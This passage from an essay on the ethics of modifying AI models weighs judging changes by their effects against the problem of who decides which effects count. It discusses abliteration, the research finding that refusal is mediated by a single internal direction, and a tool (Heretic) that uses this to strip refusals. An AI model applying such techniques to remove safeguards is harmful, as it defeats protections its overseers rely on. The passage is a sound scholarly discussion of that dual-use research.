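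Defenders of this view can reply that people rarely need certainty and can make a change in stages, watching the results. A hospital can try its franker model on one ward and go back to the old one if the advice gets worse. This is a good reply for a private copy, but not for a published one, which nobody can recall. Judging by effects therefore gives a reason to be stricter about sharing an altered model than about using it.

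People also need to agree on which effects are bad. A Chinese censor, for example, would count better-informed readers among the harms of R1 1776. If a host, a court or a safety board judges the effects, its decision has to be binding on somebody, which requires some of the authority that this view was supposed to make unnecessary.

The research behind abliteration shows how hard it is to judge effects in advance. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) wrote *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to explain how refusal works inside a model, which researchers understood poorly. Yu and colleagues used the same idea to make refusals more robust, and Weidmann's Heretic uses it to remove them. Andy Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether people should be free to share abliterated models.
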